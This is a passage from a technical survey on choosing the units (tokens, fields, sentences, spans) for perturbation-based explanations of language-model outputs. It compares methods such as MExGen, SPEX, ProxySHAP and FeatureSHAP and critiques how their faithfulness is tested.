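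CafGa displays the deletion and insertion curves partly to counter this bias. The curves can expose a bad ranking, but Boyle and colleagues point out that the test is partly circular, because both it and the scores come from removing text. A user can also keep redrawing the units until the fidelity looks good. With ten responses per masked text, an estimated probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, so some improvements will be due to chance. Fixing the units before seeing any scores would prevent this redrawing.

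### Records that mix fields and free text

A record with table fields and a long note needs units of different sizes. Numbers and categories are best kept whole, to avoid the broken values that Chaudhary and colleagues describe, while the note needs smaller units so that the explanation can show which part mattered. Burton and Al Moubayed's masker combines both kinds of unit. Burton and colleagues applied it to veterinary records with 31 variables, including the clinician's note, which models used to predict whether an animal would die within 28 days.

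In that study, Burton and colleagues treated two categories, breed and region, as text and joined them to the note because each has more than 30 possible values. The masker could therefore again hide part of a breed's name.

The importance of the note depended on how Burton and colleagues presented the scores. They explained predictions on 1,000 records from an ensemble that gave equal weight to a table model and PetBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on veterinary notes. When they summed the scores within each field, the note was the most important field on average. But when they ranked individual phrases against individual field values, low ages took all of the top 100 places for predicting survival, and high ages took 89 of the top 100 for predicting death.

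These rankings are consistent because age has one score per animal, while the note's influence is spread over many phrases. Still, one phrase, "generally slowing down with age", scored −0.28, further from zero than the score for any animal's age.

Adding up the phrases' scores can hide opposite effects, as grouping income with debts did in the loan example. Ignoring the signs would avoid this, but the total would then grow with the number of phrases even if most scores are noise. Showing the signed total with the strongest positive and negative phrases is more informative.

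Measurements over time raise a similar question. Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, predicted the spread of cancer from hospital notes and six months of laboratory results and prescriptions. They treated each token position in the notes and each time step in the other data as a separate unit. Separate time steps can show when a change mattered. But if a test result hardly changes, masking one month leaves five similar values in place, so each month may get a low score even if the model relies on the test.

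Scores from separate runs, such as field scores from one and phrase scores from another, should not go into one ranking. *Dimensions of Power* warns that changing how units are grouped changes the game, so the scores are not directly comparable. Scoring all the units in one run puts them on a common scale, but the way the note is split still affects the scores of the other fields.

Splitting a note into phrases has the same effect as splitting a field into tokens. Suppose the output score is 1 if a record shows old age and its note contains any one of three phrases, and 0 otherwise. The phrases' Shapley values add up to only 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the note as one unit. Owen values with the note as one group give 1/2 each to age and the note, and 1/6 to each phrase. The analyst can then rank the note among the other fields and list its phrases underneath. A phrase's 1/6 can be compared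 with the values of the other phrases in the note, but not with the 1/2 for age, because a phrase is only part of a field.

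## Can an explanation start coarse and become finer?

An analyst can score the sentences of a long note first, then score the individual words in only the most important ones. This takes fewer queries than scoring every word in the note and, unlike scoring sentences alone, shows which words mattered in those sentences.

Suppose a text has ten sentences of 20 words each. Leave-one-out over words takes 200 queries, not counting the one for the full text. Leave-one-out over sentences takes 10. If the analyst then splits the top two sentences, the text consists of 40 single words and eight whole sentences, and scoring these 48 units brings the total to 58. (Eight of the 58 queries repeat earlier ones, because removing an unsplit sentence gives the same text as before, so the analyst could manage with 50.) The choice of unit matters even more for methods that remove several units at once:

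| Units | Number | Removing each one | Removing each pair | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| Two sentences split into words | 48 | 48 | 1,128 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Words | 200 | 200 | 19,900 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Refinement saves fewer queries on a single table row. With 14 fields of five tokens each, scoring the fields, splitting two of them into tokens and rescoring every unit takes 36 queries, compared with 70 for scoring every token. Splitting a numeric field also produces broken numbers, which whole-field masking avoids. Refinement is more useful for a long free-text field or a whole table. In a table of 50 rows and eight columns, scoring the rows, splitting the top two into cells and rescoring every unit takes 114 queries, compared with 400 for scoring every cell.

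### How MExGen decides what to split

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, developed this idea into a method called MExGen, for tasks such as summarizing an article or answering a question about a passage. It works as follows:

1. A parser divides the text into sentences, phrases and words. Punctuation, system prompts and template text always stay in the input, and so does the question in question answering.
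2. MExGen deletes sentences and gives each one a score for its effect on the output.
3. It rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It splits a sentence only if the sentence is among the *k* highest and its rescaled score reaches a threshold.
4. It scores the new phrases or words together with the sentences that are still whole.

With ξ for the raw scores, the rescaled score of sentence *s* is

$$\psi_s=2\,\frac{\xi_s-\min\xi}{\max\xi-\min\xi}-1$$

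For DistilBART, a small summarization model, *k* was 3 and the threshold was about 1/3. Suppose five sentences have raw scores of 0.30, 0.24, 0.10, 0.02 and −0.10. After rescaling, these become 1, 0.7, 0, −0.4 and −1. The third sentence is in the top three but falls below the threshold, so MExGen splits only the first two. For larger models, MExGen used no threshold and split the top quarter of the sentences in summarization and only the top sentence in question answering.

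Because the scale is relative, the highest-scoring sentence always gets a 1, and MExGen splits it even if removing it hardly changes the output. The rule also depends on sign, so a sentence that counts strongly against the output gets the lowest score and usually stays whole with these settings. To find what counted against an answer, an analyst can rank the sentences by the absolute value of their scores instead.

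MExGen can score units with leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP. C-LIME fits a linear model as LIME does, but removes at most two or three units at a time, whereas LIME may remove nearly all of them. L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over cases in which up to two of its close neighbours are also missing. These caps keep the masked texts close to the original and let the method work with few queries, but they also limit what it can detect. If four sentences state the same fact, removing at most three units always leaves one copy in place.

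Refinement did not always save queries. For larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose the sentences with leave-one-out, then gave C-LIME as many queries as the whole text had phrases or words. In the 200-word example, this takes 210 queries, slightly more than leave-one-out over every word, but each of the 48 units gets about four queries instead of one.

### How well the refined units do

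Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, SHAP's partition explainer, which they gave at least as many queries as MExGen. For each method, they removed units in order of their score per token until 20% of the text was gone, and plotted how far the output score fell. On these perturbation curves, as on CafGa's deletion curves, a larger area is better. The output scores differ between models, so only the areas within a row are comparable.

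| Data | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (news summaries) | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3 8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM (news summaries) | DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-3 8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
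| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. The widest gap was for Llama-3 on SQuAD, where L-SHAP reached 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. PartitionSHAP won for Flan-UL2 on CNN/DM, although MExGen was ahead over the first 5% of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP may find larger changes later in the curve because it removes larger parts of the text at once.

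These results don't show how much of the advantage comes from the units. PartitionSHAP forms its own groups of tokens, so it differs from MExGen in both unit and algorithm. The more elaborate scoring explains little of the gap on SQuAD, since even leave-one-out reached 54.9 with MExGen's units. The rest could come from better units, or from using perturbed inputs that stay close to the full text, which suits a test that removes only a fifth of it.

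The comparison with LIME as implemented in the Captum library is cleaner because it isolates the algorithm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave Captum's LIME MExGen's units and as many queries as PartitionSHAP, and C-LIME still did clearly better. The comparison doesn't test refinement, because both methods received units that MExGen had already refined, and it covers only DistilBART on XSUM.

An alternative that needs only one query is to prompt the model to identify which parts of the text it used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units and prompted two models to rank them. For Granite-3.3 on XSUM, with log probability as the output score, the model's own ranking had an area of 9.5, against about 19 for MExGen. The ranking from the larger DeepSeek-V3 came much closer on CNN/DM, with 13.5 against 14.1 for C-LIME, and equalled leave-one-out.

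The extra detail had less effect on readers. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% of choices favoured the mixed units and 44% favoured whole sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants also saw no significant difference in fidelity between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, although Boyle and colleagues' four judges chose MExGen more often.

### Fixed trees and document structure

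PartitionSHAP also works from coarse to fine, but it follows a tree of neighbouring tokens that the software builds before it runs the model. At each branch, the explainer splits a group of tokens in two and measures the effect of each half with the other half present and absent. According to SHAP, the number of queries needed for an exact calculation with a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of tokens, so 200 tokens need tens of thousands of queries.

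Analysts usually set a much lower limit. When the explainer reaches it, some groups have not yet been split, and the tokens in each one share its credit equally. SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes this as reasonable for text, where a group is a continuous passage, but potentially undesirable for tables, where separate columns share the credit. The problem is worst for a serialized row, because groups can cross field boundaries, so the end of an age and the start of a work class can receive the same score. For ordinary tables, SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* presents CoalitionExplainer, which gives the user more control over the hierarchy.

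A tree that fits the data can also reduce computation. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaced SHAP's fixed image hierarchy with one that follows each image's content, and needed fewer splits on average to locate the important regions. A tree that follows a text's sentences or fields may do the same, but the experiment covered only images.

Long inputs often come with a usable hierarchy. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) explains answers that a model draws from many retrieved documents. It scores whole documents first, then sentences in the high-scoring documents, and finally words in the high-scoring sentences. The hierarchy doesn't have to be a binary tree, since a document can have any number of sentences.

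Each added level increases the saving. For 20 documents of ten sentences, with 20 words in each sentence, leave-one-out over all the words takes 4,000 queries. Scoring the documents takes 20 queries. Splitting the top two documents into sentences leaves 38 units to score, and splitting the top two of those sentences into words leaves 76, for a total of 134 queries.

Enouen and colleagues estimate Shapley values, which takes more queries than this, so they also make each query faster. Models write answers slowly, one token at a time, but masked versions of the same input often produce an answer the model has already given. TextGenSHAP keeps the earlier answers and checks in a single pass whether the model would give one of them again. With other speedups, this cut the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes, and document-level explanations took seconds. These shortcuts require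 control over how the model runs, so someone who can only send text to a company's model can't use them.

### Important parts that refinement never reaches

The main objection to refinement is that a low score for a large unit doesn't mean that its parts are unimportant. In this invented restaurant review, a model estimates the probability that the customer was satisfied:

| Sentence | Effects | Leave-one-out score |
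|---|---|---|
| A. The starter was superb but the main course was cold. | "superb" +0.30, "cold" −0.29 | 0.01 |
| B. We will be back soon. | +0.20 if B or C is present | 0 |
| C. We have already booked for June. | +0.20 if B or C is present | 0 |
| D. The music was pleasant. | "pleasant" +0.05 | 0.05 |
| E. Parking was easy. | "easy" +0.03 | 0.03 |

Refining the top two sentences splits D and E. The analyst gets detailed scores for the music and the parking, but never learns that the food and the return visit strongly affected the model's output.

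Refinement itself causes the failure on sentence A. Leave-one-out over words would have found both effects at once. A better scoring method at the sentence level doesn't help, because the two effects are additive and total 0.01, which is also the sentence's Shapley value and Banzhaf value.

Leave-one-out misses sentences B and C because they duplicate each other, and it would miss such duplicates at the word level too. Each sentence would have a Shapley value of 0.10, which would put both at the top of the list, and C-LIME could detect them by removing both at once. But for its larger models, MExGen uses leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split, so it would leave both of these whole.

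Parts can also cancel because of how they combine. An example from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the model's verdict from positive to negative. They don't discuss refinement, but the sentence shows how it could fail. Suppose the probabilities of a positive verdict are as follows:

| Words left in the sentence | Probability |
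|---|---|
| never, fails | 0.90 |
| never | 0.20 |
| fails | 0.10 |
| neither | 0.85 |

The phrase "never fails" scores only 0.05 as one unit, so refinement would probably not split it. But removing "never" alone lowers the probability by 0.80, and removing "fails" alone lowers it by 0.70.

In tables, the result can depend on whether the analyst starts with rows or columns. In Anvekar and colleagues' table of energy sources, the hydropower row scores zero, so an analyst who starts with rows would not split it and would miss the hydropower cost cell, which does affect the answer. An analyst who starts with columns would split the cost column and find that cell.

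Testing the halves of each low-scoring sentence partly solves this problem. This takes 16 more queries for the eight unsplit sentences in the 200-word example, bringing the total to 74. In the review, the two halves of sentence A would score 0.30 and −0.29, so the analyst would know to split it. The analyst would still miss effects that cancel within one half.

### Searching for interactions among small units

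The opposite strategy keeps the units small from the start and looks for the few combinations that matter. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, does this with up to about 1,000 units. It relies on two regularities: most sets of words have no joint effect on the output, and those that do have one usually contain fewer than five words.

SPEX measures joint effects with Fourier coefficients. With *v(S)* again for the output score of coalition *S*, the coefficient of a set *T* is

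$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

This is an average over all coalitions, with a minus sign for those that keep an odd number of the units in *T*. For "never fails", the coefficient of the pair is (0.90 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.85) / 4, or about 0.36. The coefficients of "never" and "fails" alone are about −0.04 and 0.01. The pair's coefficient is much larger than either word's, although its score as a single phrase was close to zero.

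Calculating every coefficient is impossible for a long text, so SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair garbled messages. Each batch of masked texts yields sums of many coefficients. Few coefficients are large, so many sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the masks, which flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies its words. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the remaining sums again.

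SPEX needs roughly 20,000 queries for 100 units, far fewer than the 75 million possible sets of five units. With the same settings, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so 1,000 units need about 30,000. Even 20,000 queries is far more than refinement uses. SPEX can fail if many weak interactions drive the output instead of a few strong ones.

Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted the model's output on new, randomly masked texts. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score only single units. About half the words in each test text are masked, so this test measures something different from MExGen's perturbation curves, which use texts close to the full one.

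A more practical check used a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an older model, answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error most strongly to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with synonyms made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This supports the joint explanation, which predicted an effect that single-word scores would have missed.

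In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold. They noticed that when several units interact strongly, subsets of those units, such as two words out of three, tend to have strong effects too. Ensembles of decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX queries the language model on random masks, trains trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The explanations predicted the outputs of masked texts about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one score per unit.

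Their experiments used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* queries for *n* units:

| Units | Number | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fields of an Adult Income row | 14 | about 110 to 430 |
| Two sentences split into words | 48 | about 540 to 2,100 |
| Words of the 200-word text | 200 | about 3,100 to 12,200 |

For a row of 14 fields, even the highest figure is below the 800 coalitions that TabSHAP samples. An analyst with so few units does not need to start with coarser ones and could look directly for interactions between whole fields.

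ProxySPEX has a weakness related to that of refinement. In simulations, its trees did worse when the strong interactions had no strong subsets. With the invented numbers, "never fails" is such a case, because the pair has a large coefficient and each word alone has a coefficient near zero. Each split in a tree is chosen for its immediate benefit, so the trees may not split on either word. Butler and colleagues found few such cases in practice. In their sentiment and image-captioning tests, on average more than 80% of the immediate subsets of a strong interaction were also strong, but they checked only 20 inputs for each task.

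*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a newer method that also fits trees to the outputs but extracts exact interactions from the trees much faster. An optional correction uses the same queries to estimate what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. It also worked with more than 1,000 units.

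The correction helps mainly when there are few units. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30, which covers most table rows when each unit is a whole field. With *n* units, interactions among *k* of them require many more than *n*^(*k*−1) queries. For 200 words, that is far more than 200 queries for pairs and far more than 40,000 for triples. Using the correction with too few queries can make the estimates worse.

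Of the 54 datasets, 32 come from a benchmark of ordinary tables, where the models take columns as input instead of serialized text. Many of those models are ensembles of trees, which may favour ProxySHAP because it approximates models with trees. ProxySHAP also led on other kinds of model, including language models, but the tests did not include serialized rows.

Even an accurate list of interactions can be hard to use. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand is slow, and a reader has more to interpret in 200 coefficients for overlapping sets of words than in 48 scores. An analyst could refine the text first and then search for interactions among the 48 mixed units, which would take about 540 queries at the lowest setting instead of 3,100 for all the words. This search would miss any interaction between single words in sentences that the refinement left whole.

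## Do larger units give more faithful explanations?

The most direct comparison comes from software engineering. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* introduces FeatureSHAP, a version of TokenSHAP that masks whole requirements or blocks of code, and compares the two methods on the same prompts. FeatureSHAP gave less credit to irrelevant text and needed much less computation. The reduction in computation is clear, but the test with irrelevant text was easier for a method that masks whole passages. Chaudhary and colleagues tested TabSHAP without a token-level baseline, so their results don't show whether larger units give more faithful explanations for table rows.

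### How FeatureSHAP splits prompts and programs

The researchers studied two tasks: writing a Python function from a description and summarizing one in English. The descriptions have no fields, so FeatureSHAP uses GPT-4.1-mini to split each one into meaningful pieces. The prompt includes three sample splits. The model must copy the text exactly, and FeatureSHAP checks that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the description. Even one of the sample splits includes a piece, "Note that:", that means nothing on its own.

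For code, a parser builds a syntax tree, which shows how a program's statements nest. The function's opening line becomes one unit, and so does each top-level statement, so a loop and everything inside it form a single unit.

A language model may split the same text differently each time, so the researchers ran the splitter ten times on each of 1,140 descriptions. On average, the most common split appeared in 86% of runs. For at least half of the descriptions, all ten splits were identical, but for the least consistent one, the most common split appeared only twice.

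One of the researchers also split 400 descriptions by hand. The researchers compared splits by sliding a window, half as long as the average hand-made unit, along the text and counting how often two splits disagreed about whether the window's ends belonged to the same unit. The language model's splits disagreed with the hand-made ones in 12.1% of positions, compared with 25.9% for a simple rule that splits at the ends of sentences. This suggests that the language model's units are easy to read, at least for the person who split the descriptions by hand, but it doesn't show that the model under study treats them as units.

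### Scoring a passage that has no effect

The main test inserts irrelevant text into a prompt and measures how much credit it gets:

1. The researchers insert a passage at a random position. It is either a nonsense sentence, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive", or a unit from another prompt in the same dataset.
2. They run the model with and without the passage, and keep the prompt only if the two outputs are identical.
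3. They score the longer prompt with both methods. For TokenSHAP, they add up the scores of the passage's tokens.

The scores for a prompt add up to 1, so a score of 0.10 means the passage received 10% of the credit. The table gives average scores, and lower is better. In the last column, another language model, GPT-5-mini, guessed the scores after reading the prompt and the output.

| Task and model | Nonsense: FeatureSHAP | Nonsense: TokenSHAP | Borrowed unit: FeatureSHAP | Borrowed unit: TokenSHAP | Borrowed unit: GPT-5-mini's guess |
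|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 |
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 |
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 |
| Writing code, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
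| Summaries, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| Summaries, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 |

FeatureSHAP beat TokenSHAP by a statistically significant margin in all 16 comparisons. Random scores gave the passage 0.15 to 0.19 on average. All four models are weak by current standards.

### Why the test favours whole passages

The researchers kept a prompt only if the inserted passage left the output unchanged. FeatureSHAP queries the model with the whole passage removed, which restores the original prompt, so a deterministic model must give the same output. TokenSHAP removes tokens from inside the passage, which leaves sentences such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine using sonar echoes". Nobody checked beforehand that these sentences have no effect. If one of them changes the generated code slightly, the missing token gets a positive score, which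 correctly reflects the deletion's effect.

The size of this advantage depends on which coalitions FeatureSHAP queried, which the paper leaves unclear. It gives a sampling ratio of 0, which means querying only the coalitions that leave out exactly one unit. But it also excludes prompts with more than 12 units on the grounds that exact Shapley values would take too many queries.

Two results suggest that the methods removed one unit at a time. When the researchers measured resource use, FeatureSHAP queried an average of seven coalitions per description, whereas computing exact values for seven units requires 128 coalitions. TokenSHAP's median score for a nonsense passage was 0.000 in four of the eight tests. If token scores can't be negative, the passage's total can round to zero only if every token in it scores almost exactly zero. This is likely if removing each token alone left the output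 unchanged, but very unlikely if each score was an average over random coalitions.

If FeatureSHAP did remove one unit at a time, and rescales its scores as TabSHAP does, its success follows almost entirely from the choice of prompts. With *v*ⱼ for the similarity to the original output when only unit *j* is missing, and at least one unit whose removal changes nothing, the final score of unit *j* is

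$$\phi_j=\frac{1-v_j}{\sum_k(1-v_k)}$$

For the inserted passage, *v* is 1 and the score is 0, regardless of the other units. With a deterministic model, FeatureSHAP would get a perfect result every time. The small positive averages could come from slight randomness in the models' outputs or from additional coalitions in some runs.

The result would be more impressive if the scores used all coalitions. With seven units, the passage's score would then average 64 comparisons, each with a different subset of the other six units, and the choice of prompts would determine the outcome of only one.

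Adding up rescaled token scores puts TokenSHAP at a further disadvantage, because no score is negative and small random changes therefore add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a prompt has 140 tokens, 12 of them in the irrelevant passage. Deleting any one of these 12 slightly changes the wording of the generated code and lowers the similarity by 0.01, while deleting any other token lowers it by 0.02. The passage then gets 0.12 / 2.68, or about 4.5%, of the credit, even though removing all of it changes nothing.

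The test is also limited to prompts on which an addition made no difference, so the model may be less sensitive to wording there than on other prompts. For GPT-4.1-nano, this left only 127 of the 1,140 descriptions in the nonsense test and 54 in the test with borrowed units.

Finally, a low score for irrelevant text doesn't show that the other scores are right. A method that gave all the credit to the first line of every prompt would do very well on this test. GPT-5-mini guessed the scores without seeing how the model responded to masked prompts. On code from GPT-4.1-nano, it gave the borrowed unit 0.014, against FeatureSHAP's 0.025, a difference that was not statistically significant. It could have done this well just by noticing which text was out of place.

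The researchers also showed six FeatureSHAP explanations to 37 people, mostly doctoral and master's students. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. But the faithfulness question asked whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important. People can answer this only from their own judgement, so the faithfulness ratings measure plausibility. The participants saw no token-level explanations for comparison.

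### Time and money

The savings don't depend on how the researchers chose the prompts for the irrelevant-text test. They measured costs on 400 prompts for each task:

| | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions per prompt, writing code | 7 | 142 |
| Coalitions per prompt, summaries | 5 | more than 120 |
| Time, writing code with GPT-4.1-nano | 15 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Time, writing code with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 14 seconds | 58 seconds |
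| Time, summaries, all models | 1.5 to 3.4 seconds | 9 to 28 seconds |
| Cost, writing code with GPT-4.1-nano | $0.002 | $0.015 |
| Cost, summaries with GPT-4.1-nano | less than $0.0002 | $0.005 |

For code, FeatureSHAP makes about a twentieth of the queries but takes about a quarter of the time, probably in part because it first has to ask GPT-4.1-mini to split the description. For summaries, where a parser does the splitting, the time saving is larger.

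An analyst could use the model calls saved by larger units to get a better estimate. With seven units, evaluating all 128 coalitions would give exact Shapley values for the units and take fewer model calls than removing each of 142 tokens once. A fair comparison between unit sizes would therefore use the same number of model calls for each, and the paper doesn't report one.

### Deletion curves with steps of different sizes

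Deletion curves test the scores of both important and irrelevant parts. They are hard to compare across unit sizes because deleting a large unit removes more text in one step. Boyle and colleagues plot the share of words or tokens removed on the horizontal axis, which corrects for the amount of text but not for how a partial deletion affects the model.

The income row from the earlier sections shows the problem. Suppose that age has three tokens and that work class and education have four each. One tester deletes whole fields in the order education, age, work class. Another deletes single tokens in the same order, starting with the four tokens of education. Both plot the probability against the share of tokens removed, so a smaller area is better. The result depends on how the model reads a damaged field:

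| How the model reads a field | Area when deleting whole fields | Area when deleting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the field only if all the tokens are present | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| It uses the field as long as any token is present | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The order of the text is the same in all four cases. In the first row, deleting one token of the education field has the same effect as deleting the whole field, so the probability falls early. In the second row, deleting tokens from education has no effect until the last one is gone. A token-level explanation could therefore look better or worse than a field-level one even when both give the same ranking.

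Using the same steps for both explanations removes this difference but creates another. If the tester deletes whole fields, they first have to combine token scores into field scores, and a sum or an average may rank the fields wrongly. If the tester deletes single tokens, they have to order the tokens within each field arbitrarily, because field scores don't rank them. Each test favors the explanation whose units match the ones deleted. An analyst can run both tests, and a result that holds in both is more convincing than a result from one alone.

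### Removing the same number of tokens

Another approach is to give every explanation the same token budget. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) does this for explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. Each pair links two parts of the input, such as a claim and its evidence. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes this study and illustrates the explanations with a claim about the Rodney King riots. A token explanation might pick out "Rodney" and "USA", while a span explanation might link "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence.

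Sun and colleagues first counted the different tokens in the highest-scoring span pairs. They then selected the same number of tokens from each of the other two explanations, starting with the highest scores. They tested comprehensiveness by replacing the selected tokens with mask tokens and recording whether the model's prediction changed. They tested sufficiency by masking all the other tokens instead and recording whether the prediction stayed the same.

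They used BERT and BART, both small and old models, on two datasets, and derived each kind of explanation from Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients. This gives 12 comparisons. Single tokens did best on comprehensiveness in seven and token pairs in the other five, so spans never came first. On sufficiency, spans did best in seven and single tokens in three. (The plots label low sufficiency scores as better, although the formula counts predictions that stay the same, so this second result deserves some caution.)

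Sun and colleagues explain that a span includes words that contribute little to the prediction. These words use up the budget when the aim is to change the prediction by removing words, but they provide useful context when the model sees only the selected words. For example, with a budget of four tokens for the income row, one explanation selects the whole education field, while the other selects two tokens of education, one of age and one of work class.

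| How the model reads a field | Delete education | Delete the four scattered tokens | Keep only education | Keep only the four scattered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs all the tokens | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Any token is enough | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the scattered tokens score better on the deletion test because they damage all three fields. They score worse on the other test because they leave no complete field. In the second row, both results reverse. Matching the number of tokens equalizes the amount of masking, but which explanation scores better still depends on how the model responds to partly masked fields.

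The experiment also doesn't test whether masking whole spans produces better scores. Sun and colleagues scored pairs of tokens, then used a clustering algorithm to group the tokens into spans and averaged the scores within each span. The perturbation-based version never masked a whole span to calculate that span's score. Its lower comprehensiveness could come from the averaging or the grouping rather than the size of the spans.

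Spans had a clearer advantage in a test of usefulness. Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, with explanations marked in its input. Spans helped it most in nine of the 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points on a 100-point accuracy measure. They also agreed better with human annotations than single tokens did. Neither result shows that spans are more faithful. Although people would find spans the most natural kind of explanation, they never came first on comprehensiveness in this study.

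### Scaling scores by the size of the unit

Scanned documents combine units that have no common size, such as words and patches of an image. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, compared 13 explanation methods on forms, receipts, letters and other documents. They add up the scores within each word or patch, then multiply the total by a scaling factor so that large units don't score highly just because they contain more numbers. With |*G*ₖ| for the size of unit *k*, the factor is

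$$w_k=\frac{\min_j |G_j|}{|G_k|}$$

The smallest unit keeps its total. If that unit is one token, the total for a three-token word is divided by three. This is the same as averaging, apart from a constant factor.

Scaling is the right correction if a program masks a whole unit and then copies the unit's score to every token, because adding up the copies would count the same effect several times. It can mislead if the token scores are separate shares of one effect. In the income row, where a field works only if it is complete, adding up token-level Shapley values and then scaling them gives:

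| Tokens in education | Calculation | age | workclass | education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sum | 0.216 | 0.092 | 0.292 |
| 4 | Sum, then scaling | 0.216 | 0.069 | 0.219 |
| 10 | Sum | 0.267 | 0.086 | 0.247 |
| 10 | Sum, then scaling | 0.267 | 0.065 | 0.074 |

With ten tokens, education scores less than a third as much as age after scaling, although deleting education from the full row lowers the probability three times as much as deleting age.

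Saifullah and colleagues evaluated all the methods with the same units and the same replacements, across eight datasets and four models. Occlusion was the most faithful method on average. It slides a window of eight tokens along the text, four tokens at a time, and measures the effect of masking each window. Raw attention, which reads scores from inside the model, came second, followed by feature ablation, which masks one word at a time, and Integrated Gradients. Occlusion also did well on their other criteria, and they judged it the most reliable method overall.

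The ranking suggests that larger units may give more faithful explanations. Occlusion and feature ablation both mask text and measure the change, but occlusion masks more text at once. Occlusion ranked higher even on tests that remove whole words, which match feature ablation's units. But its windows also overlap, so each token's score combines several measurements and may be less noisy. Many of the differences between methods were not statistically significant, and the study didn't vary window length. Testing windows of two, four, eight and 16 tokens would show whether length is responsible.

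Five of the faithfulness measures ranked the methods similarly, so the ranking is less likely to depend on one formula. Two others didn't help compare the methods. One checks whether the output changes steadily in one direction as units are removed, and it gave nearly every explanation a zero because a single small reversal is enough to fail. The other gave nearly all the methods almost the same score. However, most of the measures depend on masking, so they could share an error that their agreement wouldn't reveal.

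### Masked inputs unlike anything in training

A more fundamental objection is that, whatever the size of the unit, a model may respond to the strangeness of a masked input instead of the loss of information. This affects both the scores and most tests of their faithfulness, so a method and a test that mask text in the same way can agree even when both are misleading.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that these tests are unreliable for large language models. Their main concern is explanations that models write about their own answers, but they give three reasons that apply more widely:

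- A model may ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge. For example, it may still predict a review's sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses it.
- Unnatural text may provoke a different kind of response, such as a refusal.
- Models can react to small changes in form, such as a missing comma.

If the answer stays the same without certain words, the model didn't need them for that answer and a low score is correct, so the first reason is not really a failure of masking. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can be evidence against an explanation that names those words. Refusals are a more serious problem because they can make the output score drop sharply without showing anything about how the model reached its original answer.

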